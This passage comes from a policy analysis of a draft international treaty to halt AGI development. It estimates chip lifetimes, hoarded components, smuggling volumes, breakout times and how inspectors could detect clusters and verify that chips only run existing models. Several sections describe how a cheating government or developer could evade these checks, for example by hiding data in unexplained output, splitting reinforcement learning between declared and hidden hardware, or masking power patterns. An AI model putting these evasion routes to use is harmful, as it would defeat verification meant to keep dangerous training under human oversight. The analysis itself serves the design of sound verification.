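A blocker might hope to wait until the hidden chips wear out. If a constant share d of the remaining chips fails each year, a stock of S chips falls to S(1 − d)ᵗ after t years. At 10 per cent a year, half are left after about 6.6 years. The table shows how many of the 150,000 hidden chips would be left over a decade.

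| Yearly loss | Time until half are gone | Left after ten years | Time the survivors need for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 123,000 | 2.3 hours |
| 5% | 14 years | 90,000 | 3.1 hours |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 52,000 | 5.4 hours |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 16,000 | 17 hours |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 4,200 | 2.8 days |

Even the 4,200 chips still working in the last row could pass the draft's limit in under three days. Ageing would do more to prevent a very large training run, because those chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP.

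There are few good figures for how often chips fail permanently, and most quoted numbers measure something else. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's data-centre chips last three to six years, and the big cloud companies write off their servers over five or six. But owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity. For leading chips since the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Owners then used the chips for other work. Google said in 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. A rival that couldn't buy replacements would also have strong reason to keep old chips running.

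Interruptions during training are also a misleading measure of how quickly chips fail permanently. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta blamed 148 of them on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 interruptions had permanently disabled a GPU, the cluster would have lost 1.3 per cent of its GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 per cent in a year. But a crashed GPU often works again after a reset, so the true loss was probably lower. Despite the interruptions, training ran more than 90 per cent of the time.

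Failures were worse on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. Corrosion in a resistor worth a few cents disabled so many GPU boards that the operators had to replace thousands of them. A rival without a supplier could have lost much of its cluster this way, unless it had technicians who could find the fault and solder in a better resistor.

This evidence makes 10 per cent a year a reasonable guess for the failure rate of chips run under heavy load around the clock, though it may be too high. The rate may also change over time, because electronics tend to fail more often when new and again when old. Hardly anyone has run large numbers of AI chips for more than a decade.

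### Making them last longer

A rival could slow the losses a good deal by keeping its chips at a lower temperature, either with better cooling or by running them somewhat below full speed. Engineers usually model damage from heat with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of wear is proportional to e^(−E ÷ kT). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on the kind of damage. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption in chip testing, cooling a chip from 80°C to 60°C slows the wear about fourfold.

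The rival could also keep most of its chips switched off. If it ran 50,000 of its 150,000 chips and kept the rest in dry storage, losing 10 per cent of the running chips each year would mean replacing 5,000 a year, so the spares would last twenty years. The 50,000 running chips could still perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under eight months.

Many failures are in parts that any electronics industry can replace, such as fans, power supplies and cables. A dead processor or memory stack is harder to replace because the chipmaker bonds them into one package, but a workshop can still salvage working parts from the board. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen, China, were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export, and that one of them could repair up to 500 a month. At that rate, one firm could repair 6,000 chips a year, more than the rival in this example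 would lose.

Better algorithms could also outpace the ageing of the chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and the stock shrinks by 10 per cent, then after a year the surviving chips can do what would have taken 2.7 times the original stock. To cancel that progress, 67 per cent of the chips would have to fail each year, or 36 per cent at the lowest rate of progress in the earlier comparison, 1.57-fold. A blocker can count on ageing only if research stops almost completely, because an 11 per cent annual improvement in algorithms makes up for a 10 per cent loss of chips.

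### Parts and tools in storage

A halt would leave behind unfinished chips as well as finished ones. Nvidia alone will make the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026. If a chip takes four months to go from blank wafer to finished server, nearly 8 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's chips are in production at any moment. On the first day of a halt, inspectors would have to decide what to do with the unfinished chips.

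A country's companies can also hoard components, as Huawei did. Epoch AI notes that until the United States tightened its rules, Huawei got the processor dies for its Ascend chips from TSMC and imported the memory too. The dies came through an intermediary. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies, along with 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung.

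Epoch AI's production figures give a rough idea of how much is left. Over 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B, which has one die and four memory stacks, and 650,000 of the 910C, which has two dies and eight stacks. Together these chips used 1.9 million dies and 7.6 million stacks. That would leave a million dies and 5.4 million stacks, minus any that Huawei spoiled in assembly or that other Chinese firms used.

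About half a million of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory. At eight stacks per chip, they would use about 4 million stacks, so the stockpile should be nearly gone by the end of the year. Some analysts expected it to run out a year earlier, but new smuggling may have added to it. The TSMC dies could last longer because SMIC has also been making dies for the same chips.

Thirteen million stacks of high-bandwidth memory were enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910Cs, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If a similar stockpile of memory and unpackaged dies were in a warehouse when production stopped, no count of AI chips would include it. The owner would only need to package the parts, which is one of the easier steps in chipmaking to copy. Inspectors would therefore have to register loose dies and memory as strictly as finished accelerators.

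Chinese chipmakers have also stockpiled tools. In each of the first three quarters of 2024, nearly half of ASML's machine sales went to China, as customers there bought ahead of tighter controls. No good public count exists of how many of these machines are still uninstalled, or how many spare parts came with them. A stockpile of tools is more dangerous to a blocker than a stockpile of memory, because a tool can be reused after making a chip, while the memory is used up.

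### Scientific supercomputers

Governments own some large clusters outside the AI industry. Most of the fastest scientific supercomputers now rely on GPUs, and *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) reports that AMD is as strong as Nvidia in this market. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD accelerators, each roughly equal to an H100. At half of peak speed, they could pass the draft's limit in under six and a half hours.

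The United States uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so it would hardly let Chinese inspectors see what programs the machine runs. China would presumably refuse similar inspections at its own weapons laboratories. Exempting such machines would leave each side with a ready-made cluster that the other couldn't check. The two governments could agree to scrap them, or find a way to verify the type of computation without revealing its content, but neither would be easy to negotiate.

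Machines without GPUs can train models too. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has only general-purpose processors, yet researchers used less than a tenth of it to train a language model with 13 billion weights on 380 billion tokens (fragments of words). At the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token, training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

In 2022 Chinese researchers described software called BaGuaLu, which spread a language model of 14.5 trillion weights over the 37 million processor cores of a Sunway supercomputer. It ran at about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and at that speed 10²⁴ operations would take twelve days. The researchers were demonstrating speed and didn't produce a leading model. But the machine uses Chinese processors that no count of AI chips includes, and China has stopped entering its fastest computers in the public rankings.

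These machines are few, their owners are known, and they add little to the total. El Capitan accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. These machines matter because governments would have the strongest reasons to keep them out of an agreement.

### Old mining machines

Cryptocurrency miners have also owned enormous amounts of computing hardware. Nearly all Bitcoin mining uses chips that can compute only one function, a kind of digital fingerprint. No software can make them train a neural network, so a blocker can ignore these chips.

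Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used GPUs until September 2022, when the network switched to a method that needs no mining. At its peak that year, the network computed about 10¹⁵ fingerprints a second. One Nvidia RTX 3080, a popular gaming card, managed about 10⁸, so the network was equivalent to about 10 million of these cards. That is 1.2 million H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed, not far below Epoch AI's total for all data-centre AI chips up to the end of 2023.

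That figure overstates what the old rigs could do. Mining needs hardly any communication between cards, so miners often connected each one at about 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes a second. The cards also have little memory. A rival could rebuild the rigs with better connections, but many of the cards have since gone to gamers, so they are part of the wider question of home computers.

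Bitcoin mining sites are more useful to a rival than the mining machines. A large mine has a grid connection of 100 megawatts or more, and companies have begun converting such sites to AI data centres. A rival with hidden accelerators could install them in an old mine, where heavy electricity use would not seem unusual.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a government would need to build AGI after openly breaking an agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time needed to make enough uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and Iran put thousands of its centrifuges into storage under international seal. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually expanded its programme, and by 2024 American officials estimated its breakout time at a week or two.

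For AGI, the shortest possible time is roughly

time to get the chips running + training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each)

If AGI takes 10²⁸ FLOP and a country holds 2 million H100-equivalents, training would take about 58 days at half of peak speed. The table adds the time needed to get the chips running. For chips that no longer exist, it uses the rebuilding times given earlier.

| What the agreement did with the chips | What the country has to do first | Shortest breakout time |
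|---|---|---|
| Left them running under inspection | Expel the inspectors | 2 months |
| Stored them under seal | Reinstall them, in weeks to 3 months | 3–5 months |
| Scrapped them, but left fabs making phone processors | Restart AI chip production and build up a new stock | 2 years or more |
| Scrapped them and the EUV machines | Rebuild the industry | 10 years or more |

A real project would take longer, because developers run many experiments before a big training run and some big runs fail. But a government planning to leave might secretly do some of that work first.

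Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching secret violations don't prevent open ones, so they rely on enforcement to stop those. Two months is very little time for enforcement. Sanctions usually take years to do serious damage, so the coalition would have to go almost straight to cyberattacks or force. If the country openly violating the agreement were the United States or China, the others might not dare to do either. Gathering the chips into declared sites helps in one respect, because everyone would know where to strike.

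Scrapping the chips gives much more warning but has drawbacks beyond the loss of today's AI services. Anyone who had secretly kept 150,000 chips would own the largest AI cluster in the world, which would make cheating more tempting. Each side would also want proof that the other was destroying its chips at the same pace.

The drafters chose monitoring, but as a compromise the coalition could also scrap most of the chips and keep only those that permitted services need. In the example, destroying nine tenths of the chips would lengthen the training run from two months to nineteen. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the improvements would offset that added time in about two years.

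## Can the existing accelerators be found?

A blocker has to find the existing chips before it can monitor, seal or scrap them. Most would be easy to find because a handful of companies own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. All five companies are American, so the US government could order them to say where their chips are, then send inspectors to check.

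OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, largely from these companies. Renting makes little difference to a search, since the owners know where the chips are.

The other 6 million are harder to trace. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips but not which country they are in, and its separate map of large data centres covers less than half of the estimated stock. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and list many of the rest under "Other". Chipmakers tend to record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. The final buyer may then lease or resell the chips. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*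 (2026).

### How small a cluster could a search find?

An H100 draws 700 watts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its accelerators. The table uses these figures to calculate the power draw of five sizes of cluster. It also gives the time each would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at half of peak speed, and the date by which the drafters want authorities to have found every cluster above that size.

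| H100-equivalents | Power, chips alone | Power, whole site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 140 MW | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 14 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 140 kW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 22 kW | 2 years | Year 2 |

A site with 100,000 chips uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes. It needs its own substation and transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images. Companies also announce many of these sites in the press.

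A building for 10,000 chips is smaller, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably still find it. They suggest sending inspectors to any place with unusually high power use, including every aluminium smelter, in case someone has turned it into a data centre. Power readings alone wouldn't be enough to find a cluster next to a working smelter, because a large smelter draws several hundred megawatts and 10,000 chips would add only a few per cent.

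A cluster of 1,000 chips draws about as much power as a motorway service station with ten fast car chargers. Satellites cannot reliably spot clusters this small, and the drafters say it is unclear how hard such clusters would be to find. Investigators would depend more on paperwork and on people, such as those who sold the servers or installed the cooling.

A cluster of 100 chips fits in a few racks and draws about as much power as one of those chargers. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, which an office could keep in a well-ventilated cupboard. An inspector who had the address would recognise the servers, but hardly anything visible from outside would show that they were there.

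Scher and colleagues rated eleven ways of finding chips, once for a government searching its own territory and once for other countries checking that it had declared everything. The table gives the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, at which they thought each method would be very useful.

| Method | Government searching at home | Other countries checking |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | 16 and above | 16 and above |
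| Sales records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | None |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity use | None | 10,000 and above |
| Paying owners to sell or store chips | 16 to 100 | None |
| Undercover stings | 16 to 100 | None |
| Watching the black market | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
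| Whistleblowers | None | 16 and above |
| Tracking through chip firmware | None | None |

These ratings are the drafters' judgement, and some seem too high. Compulsory reports are very useful to other countries only if the government that collects them is honest. Sales records have the same weakness when the chipmaker is a domestic company the government can pressure. Firmware, the software built into a chip, is rated low because current chips don't report their location and an owner could refuse an update that made them report it.

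No method on the list reliably finds a cluster of sixteen accelerators if its owner keeps quiet. A domestic search would depend on the owner reporting the cluster, accepting money for it, or buying from a dealer the police were watching.

### The line at 16 H100-equivalents

Article V of the draft requires every member to register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and gather them into declared facilities. A cluster means chips in the same place, chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or chips working together on a job. Three ordinary servers of eight H100s each would count if they stood in the same building, and so would every supercomputer. (Whether a rival could join many smaller clusters over slower links is a question for the discussion of ordinary computers.)

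The drafters set the line at 16 H100s partly because a cluster that small is slow, and partly to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old games consoles would fall below the line. A lower line would be safer but harder to enforce, and the drafters expect even this one to be a challenge. They say the technical body may have to lower it to eight.

Members would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster, giving its location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. They would then update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Members would not be allowed to split up a large cluster to avoid registration, or move chips between sites to confuse the inspectors.

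Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, under their current owners, once inspectors had secured them. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them over the internet, much as cloud customers already do.

Moving chips from small clusters into large data centres would leave far fewer sites to monitor. Suppose 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are in clusters of 50. That is 200,000 chips at 4,000 addresses, while the IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide. In data centres of 10,000, the same chips would fill 20 sites. Buying them all at the 2025 price of $31,000 each would cost about $6 billion, which rich governments could easily afford. The drafters suggest offering to buy the chips, or providing cheap electricity to owners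 who would rather keep them. They also suggest buying broken chips, so that nobody repairs them for use in secret.

The plan starts with the largest clusters, because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Inspectors would go to the biggest data centres on the first day, while aircraft watched for anyone removing chips. The drafters fitted a curve to data on known AI supercomputers and concluded that authorities would register most chips quickly, but would take far longer to register most clusters.

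The deadlines seem to match the danger quite well, except for clusters just below a size threshold. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 12 days to reach the limit, and the authorities should find it by day 10. But they have until day 100 to find a cluster of 950, so an owner who ignored the order to report it would have time for about eight forbidden runs. The same problem arises just below 10,000 chips.

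The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters also conflicts with Article V, which gives members 120 days to locate and gather everything above the threshold. Presumably the drafters expect honest owners to report within 120 days and the search for unreported clusters to continue after that. They admit that working in stages gives governments more chances to hide chips. A single early deadline would leave governments less time to hide them, but the drafters doubt that intelligence services could search for clusters of every size at once.

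### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smugglers have been evading American controls on AI chips since 2022. Their success is the best available evidence of how well governments can track chips.

The earlier figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

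Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s, left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI discounted that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the figure up for undetected cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all cases. This gave 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

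The assumed detection rate matters most in this calculation, and the evidence for it is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on research into other crimes, which suggests that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. The plausible range for chips runs from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators detect 10 per cent, the true total is eight times what it would be at 80 per cent.

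The other method started from the market inside China. Journalists had counted dozens of dealers offering restricted chips and asked some of them how much they sold. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year, which was very uncertain (between about 200 and 12,000). After adding chips that buyers obtained without a dealer, it estimated a total of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

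The final estimate averages the two models, with somewhat more weight on the documented cases. Its range is narrower than either model's, which is reasonable only if the two are wrong for different reasons. They may be wrong for the same reasons, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Other estimates are similar, including ChinaTalk's of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

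Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' figures rarely match, since goods pass through third countries and officials value them differently, but these reasons are unlikely to fully explain a sixfold difference. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers contained the same mix of chips as those in the largest American case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia alone.

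Researchers using public records seem able to prove that chips are smuggled, but not to find most of them. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these totals almost certainly understate the trade. At normal prices, they would buy fewer than a thousand H100-equivalents, which is less than a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's central estimate.

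### What prosecutors have achieved

The largest American case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. Prosecutors allege a scheme worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

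Another large share of the known cases involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly of a newer generation, have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Sales records were enough to establish that tens of thousands of chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

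Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. It treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, which together make up nine tenths of its documented total of 282,000 chips. But on 8 December 2026 US prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, with using his companies to hide that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If the missing Megaspeed chips are among the 141,000 already counted for Super Micro, the total could fall to as little as 171,000.

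Other cases are smaller. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that US authorities have also arrested the owner of a Californian company over servers worth more than $300 million. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people and alleged that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At eight chips per server, that would equal roughly 1,400 H100s. This is a minor case for this trade, but the servers could train a model past the MIRI draft's limit in about nine days.

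Governments have been slow to respond. In March 2025, the United States was already asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). It did not announce licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries until November 2026, and it exempted buyers with American headquarters.

The courts are even slower. According to the Super Micro indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors brought charges in 2026, and Liaw is due in court in May 2027. That may be fast enough to punish smugglers and deter others. But those servers were equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, and a single owner could have used them to pass the draft's limit in ten hours.

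### Would a stronger regime do better?

A coalition that included China would have large advantages over the agencies that enforce today's export controls. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly. Epoch AI guesses that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen. Chinese police could seize the dealers' records and trace the chips to their buyers. Catching one habitual smuggler also tends to expose earlier shipments, which is especially useful for finding chips that have already arrived.

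Hidden chips would also be less valuable to most buyers. A Chinese company can use smuggled chips today to run a public service and earn money from it. Under the treaty, it would have to hide the data centre, the staff and the product. Ordinary commercial smuggling would probably shrink, and the remaining buyers would mostly be people who wanted to train a forbidden model. Those buyers might pay far more for each chip, though, which would attract smugglers. More than $1 billion of restricted chips reportedly entered China in about three months in 2025, after the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

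Inspections would need to improve too. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants deceived the company's auditors and US government inspectors, and prepared for one official visit the night before. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, lists "periodic" audits as one way for exporters to show that chips are where they should be. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that audits must be random or come at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro allegations support the point.

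Even much better detection might leave too many chips hidden. Suppose owners try to hide 3 per cent of the 40 million H100-equivalents that probably existed by autumn 2026, or 1.2 million. Investigators would miss 900,000 if they found a quarter of these, and 12,000 even if they found 99 per cent. A single owner with all 12,000 could still reach the draft's limit in a day. The chips would more likely be scattered among many owners who don't know one another, few of whom could do much harm. The coalition should therefore worry most about anyone able to collect hidden chips in one place.

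### When the government is hiding the chips

A government is the owner best able to hide accelerators. It can exempt a secret site from reporting, alter the sales records of its own chipmakers, supply the electricity from a military base and tell the police not to look. Domestic searches are the main way to find clusters below 10,000 chips, but in this case the government running the search would also be protecting the cluster. China could also use Huawei's chips, which never pass through a foreign seller.

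If foreign intelligence services can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators, a government could keep a slightly smaller one. That cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, 300 times the draft's limit. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about four months. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take over thirty years, so a project that needed one would have to grow large enough for others to notice.

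Other countries could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under Article X, the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Smuggling out 1,000 accelerators would then be difficult.

Getting permission to inspect might be harder. The MIRI draft requires the United States and China to agree on every challenge inspection, so either could veto a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any country. If intelligence services had a list of 200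 suspicious buildings in one country, checking them all would take ten years.

A veto would arouse suspicion, and the draft permits sanctions or even attacks based on credible evidence, even without an inspection. But both governments have military sites they would want to keep foreigners out of for other reasons, so a veto wouldn't prove much.

The remaining way to find hidden chips is through people inside the project. The drafters rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size, because even a secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, some of whom may be afraid of what they are building. Their draft would protect anyone who reports hidden chips in good faith, along with relatives and associates at risk. It would cancel secrecy agreements that forbid such reports, provide anonymous channels, and require members to offer asylum and safe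 travel. American law has done something similar for defectors. A 1949 act lets the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year with their families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

The draft doesn't offer informants cash rewards, because governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country. Leaving them out may be a mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays successful informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and a person risking prison might want at least as much.

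If each of n people has a chance p of informing in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 200 people on a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. On these assumptions, a large project would be hard to keep secret, but a small one might stay secret for years.

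The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 1 per cent is far too high for a closed state. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. If 30,000 people worked there for 15 years and one of them made the decisive disclosure, the rate was one in 450,000 per person per year. At that rate, a secret AGI project with 200 staff would have a 0.04 per cent chance of exposure each year. Asylum, easier travel and fear of superintelligence should raise that chance, but a closed state could choose its 200 people carefully and keep their families in the country.

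## Once found, can chips be restricted, switched off or destroyed?

A handful of companies own most of the world's accelerators, so if their governments agreed to a halt, inspectors could enter the main data centres within days. The mildest option is to leave the chips running and check what they compute. Inspectors could also slow the links between chips, add locks, cut the power or shred the hardware. If they couldn't get in, a government might bomb the building.

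### Telling old models from new training

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, the technical body could use several methods to distinguish forbidden training from the permitted running of existing models. It could post inspectors at the site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. It could also require operators to declare what their chips are doing, then re-run some of that work to check the declarations.

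Some private businesses already have permanent government inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat plants can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. The IAEA watches nuclear sites through more than 1,400 cameras.

The operator first declares which model a group of servers is running, so that inspectors can re-run its work. A device on the network cable records everything that goes in and comes out, in a scrambled form that the operator can't alter later. Inspectors pick some requests at random, have the operator unlock those records, and feed the same requests to the declared model on a computer both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the recorded answers came from some other program, checking 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

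Even an honest operator's answers won't match perfectly, because chips may add up a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and the different rounding errors can change the occasional word. Early versions of the check leave about 1 per cent of the output unexplained, and a cheat could hide data there.

A matching answer also doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would have to work out how much computing the declared requests needed and compare that with how much the servers could have done. They could fill the spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back at unpredictable times, which would leave the operator no room to store a secret model.

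Power readings can reveal a very large training run because thousands of chips pause and resume together. When Meta trained Llama 3, this could make the data centre's power draw jump by tens of megawatts. When chips serve the public instead, their power use follows daily demand, which is higher when people are awake. An operator could make the two patterns harder to tell apart by running pointless calculations during the pauses in training.

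Total electricity use is a much poorer guide. H100s running at half their peak speed use about 200 megawatt-hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit. A data centre with 100,000 of them uses that much in under three hours, so a forbidden run would account for about 0.03 per cent of the chips' yearly consumption. Accounting for 95 per cent of the site's computing wouldn't be enough either, because the other 5,000 chips could reach the limit in a little over two days. Those 5,000 chips would need more than six years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so these checks are much better at preventing giant runs than at enforcing the draft's limit.

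In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues propose combining six largely independent methods of detecting violations. One relies on features built into the chips, two on devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If three methods each missed half of all violations for unrelated reasons, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But a government that controlled both the site and its staff might defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology still has to be built or tested against serious attack.

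It is harder to check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as research into superintelligence. The drafters worried less about this in August 2025 because they doubted that models at the time could contribute much. Models have improved a lot since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need this check from the start. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but an ordinary-looking programming question is much harder to judge.

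### Could inspectors just slow the links?

Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does, so limiting the speed of the links between servers could be a cheap way to prevent training. Suppose servers training a model with 100 billion weights must share one byte of corrections per weight at every step. A server with eight H100s typically has network links that carry about 400 gigabytes a second, enough to send those corrections in a quarter of a second. If the links were limited to 100 kilobytes a second, sending the corrections would take nearly 12 days, and a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 300 years. The limited links could still carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, which may be enough for a rack of servers answering users.

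Inspectors could unplug the fast cables between racks almost immediately, and simple devices could keep the remaining links within the permitted speed. Article VII allows these limits, and also limits on the chips' speed and arithmetic precision. Scher and colleagues think that, with 2025 training methods, slow links would effectively restrict the chips to running models rather than training them.

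The inspectors would have to leave the fast links within each rack in place, because even running a large model takes many chips. One of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks is equivalent to about 180 H100s. At half of peak speed, it could pass the draft's limit in about two months without exchanging data with another rack. Slower links between racks would still seriously hinder a training run that needs thousands of racks.

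A developer might also train with much less communication by compressing the corrections, or by letting separate groups of chips train for days before combining their results. It could also get round the restriction with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour the successful attempts. Making the attempts is mostly the same work as answering users, so a cheat could do it on the declared servers while a small hidden cluster adjusted the weights.

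A cheating developer would need to get the best attempts out of the racks and the updated model back in. The best attempts might fit into the 1 per cent of output that re-running can't explain. If the developer divided its model into 3-gigabyte parts, sending one to a rack at 100 kilobytes a second would take about eight hours. Developers normally update a model much more often than that during reinforcement learning, but the delay might be tolerable.

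Stricter checks could probably stop this with today's methods. Inspectors could wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, erasing an incoming model before it fully arrived. They could account for more than 95 per cent of the computing, or make re-running accurate enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the output unexplained. Nobody has demonstrated any of these at the necessary scale, and getting them ready might take a year.

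So governments could quickly make training harder, but they probably couldn't stop it quickly. Slower links might still give governments enough time to develop stronger controls, unless capable AI models found a way around the slower links first. The draft would restrict research into training across scattered sites partly for this reason.

### Locks and trackers in the chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to a chip that reports how the chip is used or limits how its owner can use it. A good one would reduce the need for inspectors, and chips could stay where they are.

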